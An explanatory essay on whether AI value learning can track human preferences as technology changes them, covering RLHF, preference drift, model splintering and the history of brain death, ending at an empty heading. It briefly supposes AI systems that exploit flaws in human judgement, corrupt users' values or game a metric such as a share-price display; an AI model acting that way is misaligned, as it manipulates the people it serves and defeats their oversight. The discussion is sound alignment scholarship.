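# Changing human values in a world transformed by AI, and whether they can still be learned

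## What learning human preferences requires

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, their ratings of its answers, and what they say when asked. Researchers took it up because nobody knows how to write human values down as rules that a machine could safely follow literally. For the approach to work, what people want must stay stable long enough for the system to learn it, and must cover the situations in which the system will act. If AI changes society quickly, both conditions may become harder to meet.

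Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley working on these methods, gave an example in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If people could one day run their minds as software, they could also copy them. "One person, one vote" is about as clear a principle as modern politics has, but if one voter in an electorate of 100,000 made a million copies of herself, she and her copies would cast about 91% of the ballots. Shah thought this looked bad, but he also thought present egalitarian values would probably recommend it if extended to this case, because people have never had to think it through. He expected that a machine that learned the principle from today's behaviour and then pursued it into that future would be "weirdly wrong in strange ways that we can't predict".

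The machine in this story may have read everyone correctly. Every ordinary election on record fits both the rule "each mind gets a vote" and the rule "each mind gets a vote unless it is a copy", because no voter has ever had copies.

### From choices to scores

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. For example, a woman who cycles past a cheap supermarket every Saturday to shop at a more expensive one gives evidence that she cares about something besides price and distance. The hope is that, with enough such observations, a machine could infer what she wants and help her get it.

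People also make mistakes, and the method has to allow for them. In an example for the Future of Life Institute, Shah described a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically and misses a paper deadline. An algorithm that assumes perfect planning would have to infer that graduate students like missing deadlines. It also could not improve on the student's behaviour, because it would already treat that behaviour as optimal.

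The usual fix is to assume that people choose well on the whole, with some randomness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much good the person can expect from c and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option.

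Language models mostly learn human preferences from a simpler kind of evidence, people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

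A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the verdicts. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the probability that a person picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, because only the gap matters. A gap of 3 gives 0.95, and no gap gives an even 0.5. Training works backwards from the verdicts: if people picked A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the procedure moves the scores until the gap is close to 1. (With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula turns into this one. Inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF share more than their separate literatures suggest.)

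Developers no longer shape models with RLHF alone. Lambert describes it alongside newer training on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert also notes that many teams now use AI raters in place of some or all human ones, though the leading developers do not publish the proportions. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF, drops the separate reward model but still learns from preference comparisons, so it inherits any assumptions behind them.

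### What the methods take for granted

The first assumption behind learning human preferences is that they exist. A preference here means a person's ranking of options. It is narrower than a value, which is a general and lasting concern, such as fairness, from which many rankings follow. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts "human preferences and goals exist" first in its numbered list of the field's assumptions. It also cites behavioural economists who doubt this and suspect that "preference" is just a convenient label for a mixture of habit, duty, social expectation and law.

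Preferences must also stay stable while the learner collects evidence. Reinforcement learning was developed for problems where the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, whereas human preferences, Lambert writes, "constantly drift". They may even drift during a rating session, though the training procedure treats each rating as independent of the last. Practitioners assume that the reward function remains a usable target despite these shifts, but Lambert and colleagues class this as a "presumption" that theory does not support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it reasonable to treat preferences as static in brief interactions, but not for assistants that stay with a person for a long time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds that current fine-tuning methods still treat preferences as homogeneous and static.

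To be learned, human preferences have to show in behaviour, in a form the learner can read. This can fail when a rater chooses between two answers, because the choice doesn't show the rater's reasons. A rater who picks the gentler reply may value kindness, or may have found the other one badly written.

Last, what the system learned must still hold where people use it. It may not hold under what machine-learning researchers call distributional shift, a difference between the situations in which a system learned something and those in which people use it. For example, a program might learn to tell cows from camels from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It can get a perfect score by looking only at the ground, but it will then label a cow on a beach "camel" and give no sign of a problem. Reward models can make the same error. *Preference Learning for AI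 Alignment* (2025) warns that a model relying on statistical associations alone can learn to favor features that merely accompany what people like. If the careful answers in the training set also happened to be the long ones, the reward model may reward length. Lambert and colleagues give a plainer case, a system that developers train on mostly English preferences and then offer to users who write in many languages.

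Distributional shift is a change in the situation, and it can cause problems even if nobody's preferences have changed. In the photograph example, there is also a right answer both before and after the shift, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. With copied minds, it is much less clear that there is a right answer for a better learner to find.

### Tuesday's appointment and the rest of history

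How much these assumptions matter depends on how much the machine is asked to learn. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning* (2015), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two meanings of "learn what I want". A narrow learner learns a person's current goals, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. An ambitious learner learns her preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to carry on without her if she died tomorrow, and it might take quite different steps from hers to reach them.

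A narrow system that helps run next month's election needs to know the current electoral law and what the officials it works for want, and it can ask when it meets something unusual, such as a copied voter. An ambitious system already needs a position on copied voters and on everything else that might arise. Christiano's examples included population ethics (how to weigh lives that do not yet exist), which kinds of creature deserve concern, and technologies nobody has foreseen. He doubted that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases.

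Shah defended a similar doubt in his essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), even while assuming unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including observations of people placed in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives so far. A reader objected that this would not be enough, because someone with different life experiences is a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now and keeping her real memories, but he conceded that if experience does change values that much, the whole framework of finding "the true human utility function" is doomed, even with unlimited simulated data.

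Narrow learning may not be enough because, as *ambitious vs narrow value learning* acknowledges, a sufficiently clever machine will be able to make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will want to use them. Christiano answered that some narrow goals can still guide such plans. People already have the goals of "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and "better understanding the world and what I want". A system that served these goals could keep asking its users questions as circumstances changed, and would never have to settle the hard cases on its own. The proposal still needs a robust concept of control, and Christiano said that the relationship between narrow learning and the larger problem was not well understood.

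Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by a different argument. They accept learned reward functions for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost, but reject them as a summary of what is good for a person overall. A rater who judges how well a reply follows an instruction has not judged that broader question.

### Four ways to be uncertain about a preference

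Go back to the 73 verdicts out of 100. Perhaps the sample is small and the true rate is 65, or 80. Perhaps all the raters prefer A and their attention slipped 27 times. They may have preferred A for the first 73 comparisons and then changed their minds. Or nobody had a view, everybody had to click something, and A was on the left. The Bradley-Terry formula returns a gap of about 1 in every case. (It does so too if 73 people firmly want A and 27 firmly want B, but that is disagreement between people, and raises the separate question of whose preferences to serve.)

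If a learner's only problem is too little data, more data will solve it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes the ideal case, in which every choice perfectly reflects the person's preference and every pair of options keeps coming up. The growing record of choices then eventually identifies the whole ranking. This result depends heavily on the second condition. Another million comparisons in English add little about what Hindi speakers want, and none are available from a society that does not exist yet.

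Response noise is variation in a person's answers, from tiredness for instance, while what they want stays the same. More data helps here as well if the errors are random. With 100 verdicts, the standard error on that 73% is about 4.4 percentage points; with 10,000, it is about 0.4. Errors that lean one way do not average out. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though both describe the same odds. Ten thousand answers to the "survival" wording would give a precise estimate that still included the effect of that wording.

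Preference drift is real change in what people want, and a larger archive of past answers can make a learner's errors worse. Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time until the end of June and 20% of the time from July on. A learner that pools the year's answers arrives at 50% and concludes that the person is indifferent, though they never were. Doubling the number of answers from each month only makes the learner more confident in this mistake. Recent, dated answers help if they are gathered faster than the person's preferences change, but even those have limits as evidence. Some apparent drift is milder. People try something and discover that they like it, and on one model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, their underlying desires were fixed all along and they only lacked information.

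Whether a change in preferences counts as noise or drift also depends on what the learner is for. Kanwal and Tran note in their survey of the evidence that hunger temporarily changes what people want. An app that orders tonight's dinner should account for that change, but one that plans a year's diet should probably discount it.

A person's values don't settle every question, and where they don't, there is not yet a fact for anyone to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gaps" for pairs of options where neither is better but they are not equally good either. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. Improving one option slightly can distinguish such a gap from indifference. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred dollars in the richer country should tip her towards it, but if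 her values don't settle the matter, she will be as stuck as before. They cite empirical work that finds such incomplete preferences in real people. Rating forms can easily hide these gaps. Lambert describes early RLHF projects that used an eight-point scale with no middle, so every rater had to lean towards one answer. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss.

More data cannot supply a preference that people have not yet formed, though it may show where they waver. A poll of every adult alive on whether copied minds should vote would have no sampling error, but it would still mostly record first reactions to an unfamiliar question. According to the evidence Kanwal and Tran collect, people often form preferences while being asked about them, and their answers can depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or name a price. The poll might therefore lead people to form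 an opinion about copied minds, and whoever worded it would have influenced that opinion.

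## Why values may give no answer in unfamiliar situations

The problem may extend well beyond copied voters. In December 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that human values may cover much less than people assume. He started from distributional shift, the weakness of machine learning that made a program mislabel the cow on the beach. Evolution and experience also shaped human judgement under a limited range of conditions, and Dai saw no reason to think it was free of the same weakness. An AI system could then cause trouble even while trying to help. It could give people so much power, or put them in such new circumstances, that their moral development could not keep up. Their values would then no longer apply, or would give "essentially random answers".

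People in that position would still give answers, as they would in a poll about copied minds. Dai's intuition was that such answers aren't a person's real values and that a machine shouldn't try to maximize them, though he admitted that he did not know how to state this formally.

He also worried that a helpful AI would seek out cases where human judgement fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a person badly overrates one option in every thousand. If she picks from ten options, there is about a 1% chance that they include one she badly overrates. If an assistant searches 10,000 options for the one she would rate highest, it should expect to find about ten that she badly overrates, and she may well rate them above everything that is actually good for her. Dai's own examples were entertainment more addictive than any current video game, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.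 He granted that new technology would bring some of these problems without AI, but he expected AI to make them worse, because it would probably speed up inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them. All of this could happen without anyone meaning harm, and deliberate manipulation would add to it.

Shah made a similar argument the same month, telling the Future of Life Institute that experience so far "has not trained us" to think about a future with copied people in it. One way to describe the difficulty, he said, is that each person has one enormous set of values that covers every possible environment, but knows only the part that applies to the present one. Another is that "values" just means whatever guides people here and now, which will change when the environment does. He thought everyday speech uses the word in this narrower sense. A learner could look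 for an existing answer about copied voters if people have the enormous set, even though nobody has worked it out, but there may be no answer until people live among copies if they have only the narrow kind.

Shah also passed on a point from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. The preferences people express today belong to a particular social equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour makes sense given what everyone else does. Dress codes may be an example. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a group in which bystanders can punish rule-breakers at a small loss to themselves. Some of the rules protect a victim, and others are "silly" rules that protect nobody. Enforcing the silly rules is useful in the model, because members who see bystanders punish someone for not wearing a tie learn that those bystanders would probably punish a theft too. In a city where cameras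 caught every thief, the same people might have no reason to care about ties. A machine that had recorded their disapproval as a lasting value would keep enforcing a rule that had lost its purpose.

### When one concept becomes several

*“Generalised” models*, a talk Stuart Armstrong gave while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This person could have held strong political preferences for years without needing to know how they fitted together. When Croatia declared independence in 1991, loyalty to Croatia and loyalty to Yugoslavia became different things. The person's earlier votes and speeches may never have settled which came first.

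Armstrong calls this model splintering. It happens when a person or machine moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and an idea that was clear enough in the old model becomes ambiguous or breaks down in the new one. It also happens in science. A simple theory of gases can describe "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" without specifying the gas, but a better theory has to distinguish a litre of nitrogen from a litre of oxygen.

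Armstrong gives the idea a mathematical form. A generalised model has three parts:

M = {F, E, Q}

F is a set of features, such as temperature, each with its possible values. E is the set of environments that the model allows, which are combinations of those values, and Q gives their probabilities. A relation r connects the environments in an old model to the ones in a new model that could correspond to them. In what Armstrong calls a refinement, one old environment corresponds to several new ones, as with the litre of gas. For any set A of old environments and any set B of new ones, he requires that

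Q_old(A) ≤ Q_new(r(A)) and Q_new(B) ≤ Q_old(r⁻¹(B))

Together, these two conditions mean that a refinement must preserve the old model's probabilities. If the old model gave "honourable acts" a probability of 10%, the new model's probabilities for the different kinds of honourable act must add up to 10%.

When a finer model divides an old category into kinds, the category's average score doesn't determine how good each kind is. Say people used to give honourable acts an average score of 10, and the finer model divides these acts into keeping promises (90% of past cases) and fighting duels (10%). Scores of 10 for promises and 10 for duels fit the old average, but so do 11 and 1, or 12 and −8. If people recorded only the average, the learner can't tell whether they would now want to encourage duels or ban them.

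One of Armstrong's readers objected that this problem differs from distributional shift. The program that mislabels a cow on a beach still uses the same categories, and only the pictures have changed. The reader thought engineers would need different precautions against the two problems. Armstrong was more interested in what a system should do once a problem has arisen, and suspected that lessons from one would apply to the other. For value learning, it matters more whether people know the answer, because asking them helps only if they do.

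### Teddy bears, brain emulations and Lincoln

Armstrong invented a case in which people would not know how to judge the outcome. A company puts an AI in charge after training it on good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The AI has planned everything that happens next. The public dislikes the bears, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving its shares worthless. But the shareholders own the only such bears in existence, which brings them great prestige, and the bears are good listeners and excellent managers of their owners' social media accounts.

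A company's share price is normally some guide to how well it has served its shareholders. Here it isn't, but economists could at least try to estimate the bears' monetary value and compare it with the money the shareholders lost. It is harder to say whether anybody should have made the bears at all. Armstrong was uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but he also noted that people keep pets, which are less sentient than humans. He wanted to know more about whether the bears could suffer and what they wanted, and he thought he could decide either way.

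His view might depend on which comparison occurred to him first. Someone who thinks of pets will ask whether the bears are well fed and content, while someone who thinks of servants who can never resign will ask whether anyone may own them, and might find their contentment makes it even worse. Each comparison makes certain facts seem relevant, and people tend to weigh later considerations against the view they have already formed. Two people could therefore start with the same values, reason with equal care and still disagree. A learner that polled the public after a month of news stories about lonely pensioners and their bears might record a different "preference" than if the stories had been about the brain tissue.

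The scenario is good evidence that such cases can exist, but not of how common they would be. Armstrong designed it to be ambiguous and invited readers with a firm opinion to adjust the details until they no longer had one. He also thought people have some skill at extending their values to unfamiliar situations without doing anything stupid. They rarely decide, for instance, that the right way to serve shareholders is to hack the display that shows the share price. He thought machines would need to learn this skill.

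Armstrong thought that getting most of his examples wrong would probably not be a disaster, but that some cases could be enormously important. Suppose engineers learn to run human brains as software, but imperfectly. This would solve the problem of death and might end most suffering. But the emulated people might lose their memories over a year and have to look them up as stored pictures and videos. Their personalities might change radically, or someone might have subtly altered them. People want to stay alive, remember their lives and remain themselves, and in ordinary life they can mostly have all three. They have had little reason to decide how much memory they would give up for a longer life. Waiting until they have decided is not a neutral choice, because people would keep dying in the meantime.

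Armstrong's favourite example is the secession of southern states from the Union, which began in the winter of 1860–61. The US constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether the president had the power to stop it, because the question had never come up. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. Abraham Lincoln, who took over in March 1861, claimed war powers to prevent it. Existing precedents could be extended in several ways, and a machine that had learned all of American law up to 1860 could not have found the answer in it. But many Americans had firm values about slavery and the Union, so the example is better evidence that written rules can fail to give an answer than that people's values can.

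### What the comparison with machine learning adds

Dai was puzzled that researchers who worried about how machines would behave in unfamiliar situations seldom had the same worry about humans. Paul Christiano, whose case for narrow value learning appeared above, replied that he saw little in the comparison beyond the fact that people behave badly on some inputs, by standards they would themselves endorse. He thought few researchers would dispute that, but that the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different for humans than for neural networks.

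Dai answered that the comparison had changed his estimate of how bad the problem was. He used to think of human judgement as like software with a few bugs, which goes wrong in rare cases. He now suspected that it works only in a small region that is hard to define, and behaves badly everywhere around it. The difference is like that between a calendar program that fails only on 29 February and one that works only for dates in 2018, whose users might not notice the problem until the year ends.

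This is a claim about quantity, and neither of them offered a measurement. How neural networks classify photographs is weak evidence about how far a person's sense of fairness extends. People should also do better than image classifiers, which, as Shah pointed out, can fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from. People's moral judgement has faults in everyday life, but it doesn't obviously collapse when someone changes a few imperceptible details.

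A passage in *Against most AI risk analogies* criticizes a related comparison, in which evolution "trained" humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one. People keep learning throughout their lives, so someone who grows up in a modern city has had different training from a prehistoric hunter. She is not the same trained system facing a new test. The passage is about what human evolution can teach us about AI, but it also weakens the view that people are finished models that will fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, a child who grew up among copied minds would have had practice with them that no adult has today.

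That makes speed the main issue. Dai worried that change would outpace moral development, which could happen even if people never stop learning. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that most people may not extend their values well to new circumstances, and that moral progress may happen only because new generations arrive with different views. He raised this as a possible problem and cited no evidence for it. If this is true, adapting to a new technology could take decades. An AI that changed society within five years would mostly deal with adults who had learned their values before it arrived.

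### Can values be wrong about themselves?

The program that called a cow a camel was plainly mistaken, but it is less obvious what the mistake would be if a person's values favoured something strange. One participant in the discussion of Dai's argument asked him how a value system could be wrong when it is itself the standard for right and wrong. The participant also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations, rather than rank them at random. If someone later came to prefer one, the participant thought, that person's beliefs about it had probably changed, not their values.

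Dai replied that a value somebody acquired because a cosmic ray hit their brain is more arbitrary than one they learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with deep philosophical reasons behind it. Randomly extending existing values to unfamiliar situations seemed to him closer to the cosmic ray case. He conceded to the participant that people's values probably apply to their mental pictures of the world rather than to the world directly, so if a situation is alien enough, they may be unable to picture it and therefore unable to evaluate it.

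The objection makes it awkward to call these responses errors, but a learner can have a problem even if they aren't. If the same person would approve of the bears after thinking of pets and condemn them after thinking of servants, she has two answers, and her values may not determine which one the learner should use. Indifference would be much easier to handle, because it is a real answer. But someone who was indifferent between two alien futures for humanity would let an extra hundred dollars decide between them, and few people probably would.

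People often see what a habit or a technology has done to them only after living with it for years, so an accurate model of a person today may not include what she would realise by then. Someone else in the discussion posed a dilemma that overlooks this delay. If people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, an AI with an accurate model of them will recognise those situations too.

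### Intuition and reflection

Dai's argument is much easier to accept for people's immediate reactions than for careful thought. Shah agreed with him about immediate reactions, and expected quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" in any environment unlike the present one. Dai gave an example of how they can fail to give an answer. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it acceptable for the player to switch it off? What if she saves the game first but never plans to resume it, or if an identical copy is running on the same computer? Always leaving the game on isn't a safe rule, because the computer might do more good running something else.

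One reader told Dai that he had things backwards and that gut feeling was more trustworthy than theory, because people who kill a whole class of their neighbours for the sake of a golden age are following a theory against their gut feeling. Dai thought gut feeling came from too narrow a range of cases to be reliable outside them. He later decided that people should use each to check the other.

Shah was not convinced by the stronger claim that reflection fails as well. People can reason explicitly about what they know and don't know, which ought to help them notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepted that people might eventually reason their way to correct judgements, given enough time and friendly discussion. But they could be wrong for a long while first, and perhaps only a few unusually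 good reasoners would ever get there. He also expected that some wrong arguments would be ones almost nobody could resist, and suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults show how far humans can already exploit such weaknesses. Shah agreed, on balance, that such arguments probably exist, but he still thought it was less clear that reflection fails than that intuition does.

The record Shah appealed to is impressive, but much of it comes from fields where results expose mistakes. An engineer who reasons badly about a bridge may see it fall down. But a player who deletes a million sentient creatures sees the same empty screen as one who deletes a million lines of code, so the screen doesn't show whether the deletion was wrong. Success in engineering and medicine is therefore only partial evidence that people can reason their way to good answers about copied minds. Lifelong learning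 makes this evidence a little weaker, because the people who achieved those successes had trained in the modern environment.

In the discussion of the computer game, one commenter tried to answer Dai's questions with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that destroying the last copy of a mind is wrong because it deprives everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge. Under this principle, the player may switch the game off only if she saves it and might resume it someday, and identical copies may be deleted if someone needs the resources. Dai then imagined two creatures on separate, isolated computers, one of which can blow up the other for a small reward. The principle seems to allow this, since the survivor never had access to the victim's knowledge. If the survivor did have access, and the victim was in endless agony, the principle would seem to forbid ending its life. The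 commenter replied that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case. Nobody had made an obvious mistake, and reflection had taught them something about the principle, but they still had no agreed answer about the game.

Having both intuition and explicit reasoning gives people some protection, because they often feel confused when the two disagree. Dai noted that this protection fails when both are biased toward the same conclusion, as when someone wants it to be true, or when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Shah compared this to image recognition, where pictures designed to fool one neural network also tend to fool networks with other designs, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Intuition and explicit reasoning may differ more than those networks do.

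If intuition fails but reflection still works, people may only need more time. Shah imagined them going back to the moral intuitions behind their egalitarianism and looking for another principle that respects those intuitions without letting one person's copies decide an election. He preferred to let people adapt and then find out what they want. If reflection fails too, more time might only help people argue better for the wrong answer.

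Dai doubted that an AI could avoid the problem by being careful. It might face many choices it didn't know how to make on its own, and have no way to ask its user about them without influencing what she came to want. A very cautious AI could end up doing nothing, or settling for a long series of poor options because they seemed safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt her values despite trying hard not to.

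## How earlier technologies unsettled moral judgement

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah disagreed about how people would judge situations they had never faced, and neither had measurements. History offers some evidence, because new technologies have put people in unfamiliar situations before. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for the way people's morals change as they take up a new technology. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, define it as a change in what people think is good or right and in how they act on it, and they take no position on whether the moral truth changes too.

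Swierstra (2013) argues in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* that most moral rules work as habits that people hardly notice. He calls these habits "cold" morality. For example, most people would worry about someone who had to think carefully before deciding not to kill an annoying colleague. When a new technology stops a habit from working, people start to argue about it, and cold morality becomes "hot" ethics. The argument may or may not lead to new habits.

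Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, object that habits can also change without any argument. They imagine a world where people urge each other to be chaste one year, the contraceptive pill arrives the next, and everyone simply adjusts. That would be preference drift, and a learner with recent data could follow it. In the 1960s, however, American students and their parents were confused about how people ought to behave. Nickel and colleagues call this moral uncertainty, meaning people don't know which values apply to their situation, or how. Someone this uncertain may not have a view for a poll to record.

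### How a technology changes what people approve of

The simplest way a technology can change moral judgement is by giving people a new option. Before mobile phones, nobody could blame a person who was out of the house for missing a call. Danaher and Sætra point out that people who stay unreachable now may have to justify it. Swierstra explains this with the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a duty may appear once it becomes possible. A learner that studied behaviour in 1950 would have found many missed calls, but no evidence of how people would judge someone who missed them on purpose.

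Technology also changes the consequences of existing options. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% a year to under 5%. Sex outside marriage became much less risky, and in many places it lost most of its stigma. A learner that observed only people's behaviour before the pill could not have told how much of their restraint came from a belief in chastity and how much from fear of pregnancy.

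Even after the change, behaviour can be hard to interpret. Swierstra describes a capsule of artificial blood that lets a bride in a conservative community pass as a virgin. It helps women escape the rule that brides must be virgins while appearing to confirm it. If sales doubled, a learner could not tell whether more women were ignoring the rule or more families were enforcing it.

Other technologies change what people expect of each other. On one account that Danaher and Sætra discuss, washing machines and other appliances freed women to work outside the home, and people then began to expect them to. On another, people came to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. On both accounts, the machines changed duties within the family.

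New information can reverse a judgement while the value behind it stays the same. When Swierstra was young, it was polite to offer guests a cigarette. Then X-rays and statistics showed what smoking does to the lungs, and the same offer now shocks people, though hosts may care about their guests as much as before.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) add in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that people often need a concept before a change in circumstances becomes a change in morality. Smartphones made it normal to answer quickly, but a "duty to respond" goes further by extending the idea of duty to something new. Concepts can also hold change back. For example, people who apply "moral rights" only to humans may keep doing so however intelligent robots become.

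### The ventilator and the definition of death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors seldom had to ask which organ's failure counted as death, because the brain died within minutes of the heart and breathing stopping. Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) calls the old heartbeat test "sufficiently accurate" for those conditions. Mechanical ventilators, developed in the early 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Halsband's *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (2025) describes such patients as "dead" when judged by brain activity and unaided breathing but "alive" when judged by heart function.

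This is a real case of what Armstrong calls model splintering. Almost every death on record before 1950 fitted both "people die when the heart stops for good" and "people die when the brain stops for good". A learner could have studied all of those deaths without learning which rule people would prefer once a heart could be kept beating after the brain had stopped for good.

Doctors felt the difficulty first. Nickel and colleagues quote the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who said of comatose patients in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957, anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he answered that defining death was up to doctors, "especially the anesthesiologist". One American newspaper concluded from his statement that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such patients alive, while another concluded that doctors could withdraw artificial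 means of reviving them.

In 1958, the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of a couple who had been in a car crash. The husband died at the scene, and the wife died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that both had died at the same moment, and offered to prove it with "modern medical science". The court refused to consider the evidence, because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

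A machine trained on court judgments from 1958 would therefore have given a confident answer to a question that neurologists had not settled. The judgments were clear because, as the Harvard committee later explained, the law assumed that physicians agreed on how to determine death. Different value signals from the same year can make the same question look settled or unsettled.

### What the Harvard committee settled

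Early in 1968, Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee, according to The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). The first human heart transplant had taken place the year before. The committee gave two reasons for a new criterion of death. Patients in irreversible coma burdened their families, hospitals and others who needed the beds, and "obsolete criteria" could cause controversy when surgeons sought organs.

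Its tests required the patient to show no response even to intense pain, no movement or breathing during at least an hour of observation, and no reflexes. Doctors could switch the ventilator off for three minutes to check for any attempt to breathe. A flat reading from an electroencephalograph, which records electrical activity in the brain, would help confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later, and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition.

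The committee also said that doctors should declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. If they turned it off first, they would be doing so to someone who was still alive under the law of the time, even though the patient's condition would be the same in both cases.

These tests could show that a patient would never wake up, but not that the patient was already dead. Truog told The Harvard Gazette that the step from the first conclusion to the second is "not entirely intuitive". Better measurements of the brain would have reduced doctors' uncertainty about the patient's future, but could not have settled whether to count a warm body with a beating heart as a dead person.

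Nickel and colleagues cite the observation that the rule allowing surgeons to take organs only from the dead did not change in 1968, but the definition of death did. Surgeons could then follow the same rule and take organs from patients it had previously protected. This matters for value learning because a learner that had stored the rule as a sentence would have missed the sharp change recorded by one that had stored the list of patients it applied to.

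### What remains disputed

Doctors quickly came to treat the committee's criteria as authoritative, but by January 1971 philosophers and theologians were attacking its reasoning, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* reported. The committee had expected that no new laws would be needed unless there was great controversy, but states passed their own, which varied from one state to another. In 1981 a presidential commission drew up a uniform act, under which a person is dead when either heartbeat and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped.

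All 50 states have broadly adopted brain death as a legal standard for death. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* (Ludka, Hurse and Brummett, 2025) notes that in New Jersey, a patient with a religious objection can require doctors to wait until the heart stops before declaring death. A patient could therefore be legally alive there but legally dead in another state. In 2021, a national commission began discussing changes to the Uniform Determination of Death Act, including a wider right to opt out, but it paused in 2023 because it could not reach a consensus.

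Ludka and colleagues surveyed 1,386 Americans late that year. Participants watched a two-minute video about brain death, then answered 4.4 out of 5 factual questions correctly on average. Even so, 41.9% agreed that a hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected the diagnosis, while only 24.4% would want further treatment for themselves. The gap suggests that many who agreed were respecting the family's wishes, so a learner that took 41.9% as the share of people who reject brain death would probably be wrong. The participants came from a paid online panel, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

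Health workers also remain divided. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* (Skowronski, Ramnani and colleagues, 2021) collected 45 surveys, 32 of which asked about brain death, mostly among health professionals. In most of these, about 75% accepted it as the death of the person, but in a survey from Qatar, 46.8% of physicians and 18.2% of nurses accepted it. The earliest survey dates from 1989, so the review cannot show how opinion changed around 1968.

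In a small Canadian survey from the same review, researchers asked 189 people at a public festival whether organ donors were dead after five minutes without circulation. When the donor had a prior order not to resuscitate, 68% said yes, but only 53% did when there was no order. The order doesn't change the donor's body at that moment, but the answers may still be sensible, since a heart that nobody will try to restart has stopped for good, whereas one that doctors might restart perhaps hasn't. A learner that assumed "dead" was a purely physical description could easily mistake this difference for noise.

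A technique for preserving donor organs has now called the heartbeat criterion into question as well. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how doctors declare a donor dead after circulation stops, then use a machine to restore circulation to parts of the body and keep the organs healthy. In one version, they clamp the vessels that lead to the brain. The older definition of death requires that circulation has stopped irreversibly, and it is not obvious that this requirement is met if a machine restores circulation soon afterwards.

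The length of the unclear period depends on whose judgement the learner was trying to record. Nickel and colleagues trace 10 to 15 years of inquiry before doctors had the 1968 criteria. American law had no common standard until 1981, about 30 years after the first of these ventilators. Parts of the public still haven't accepted it after 70 years.

### In vitro fertilisation

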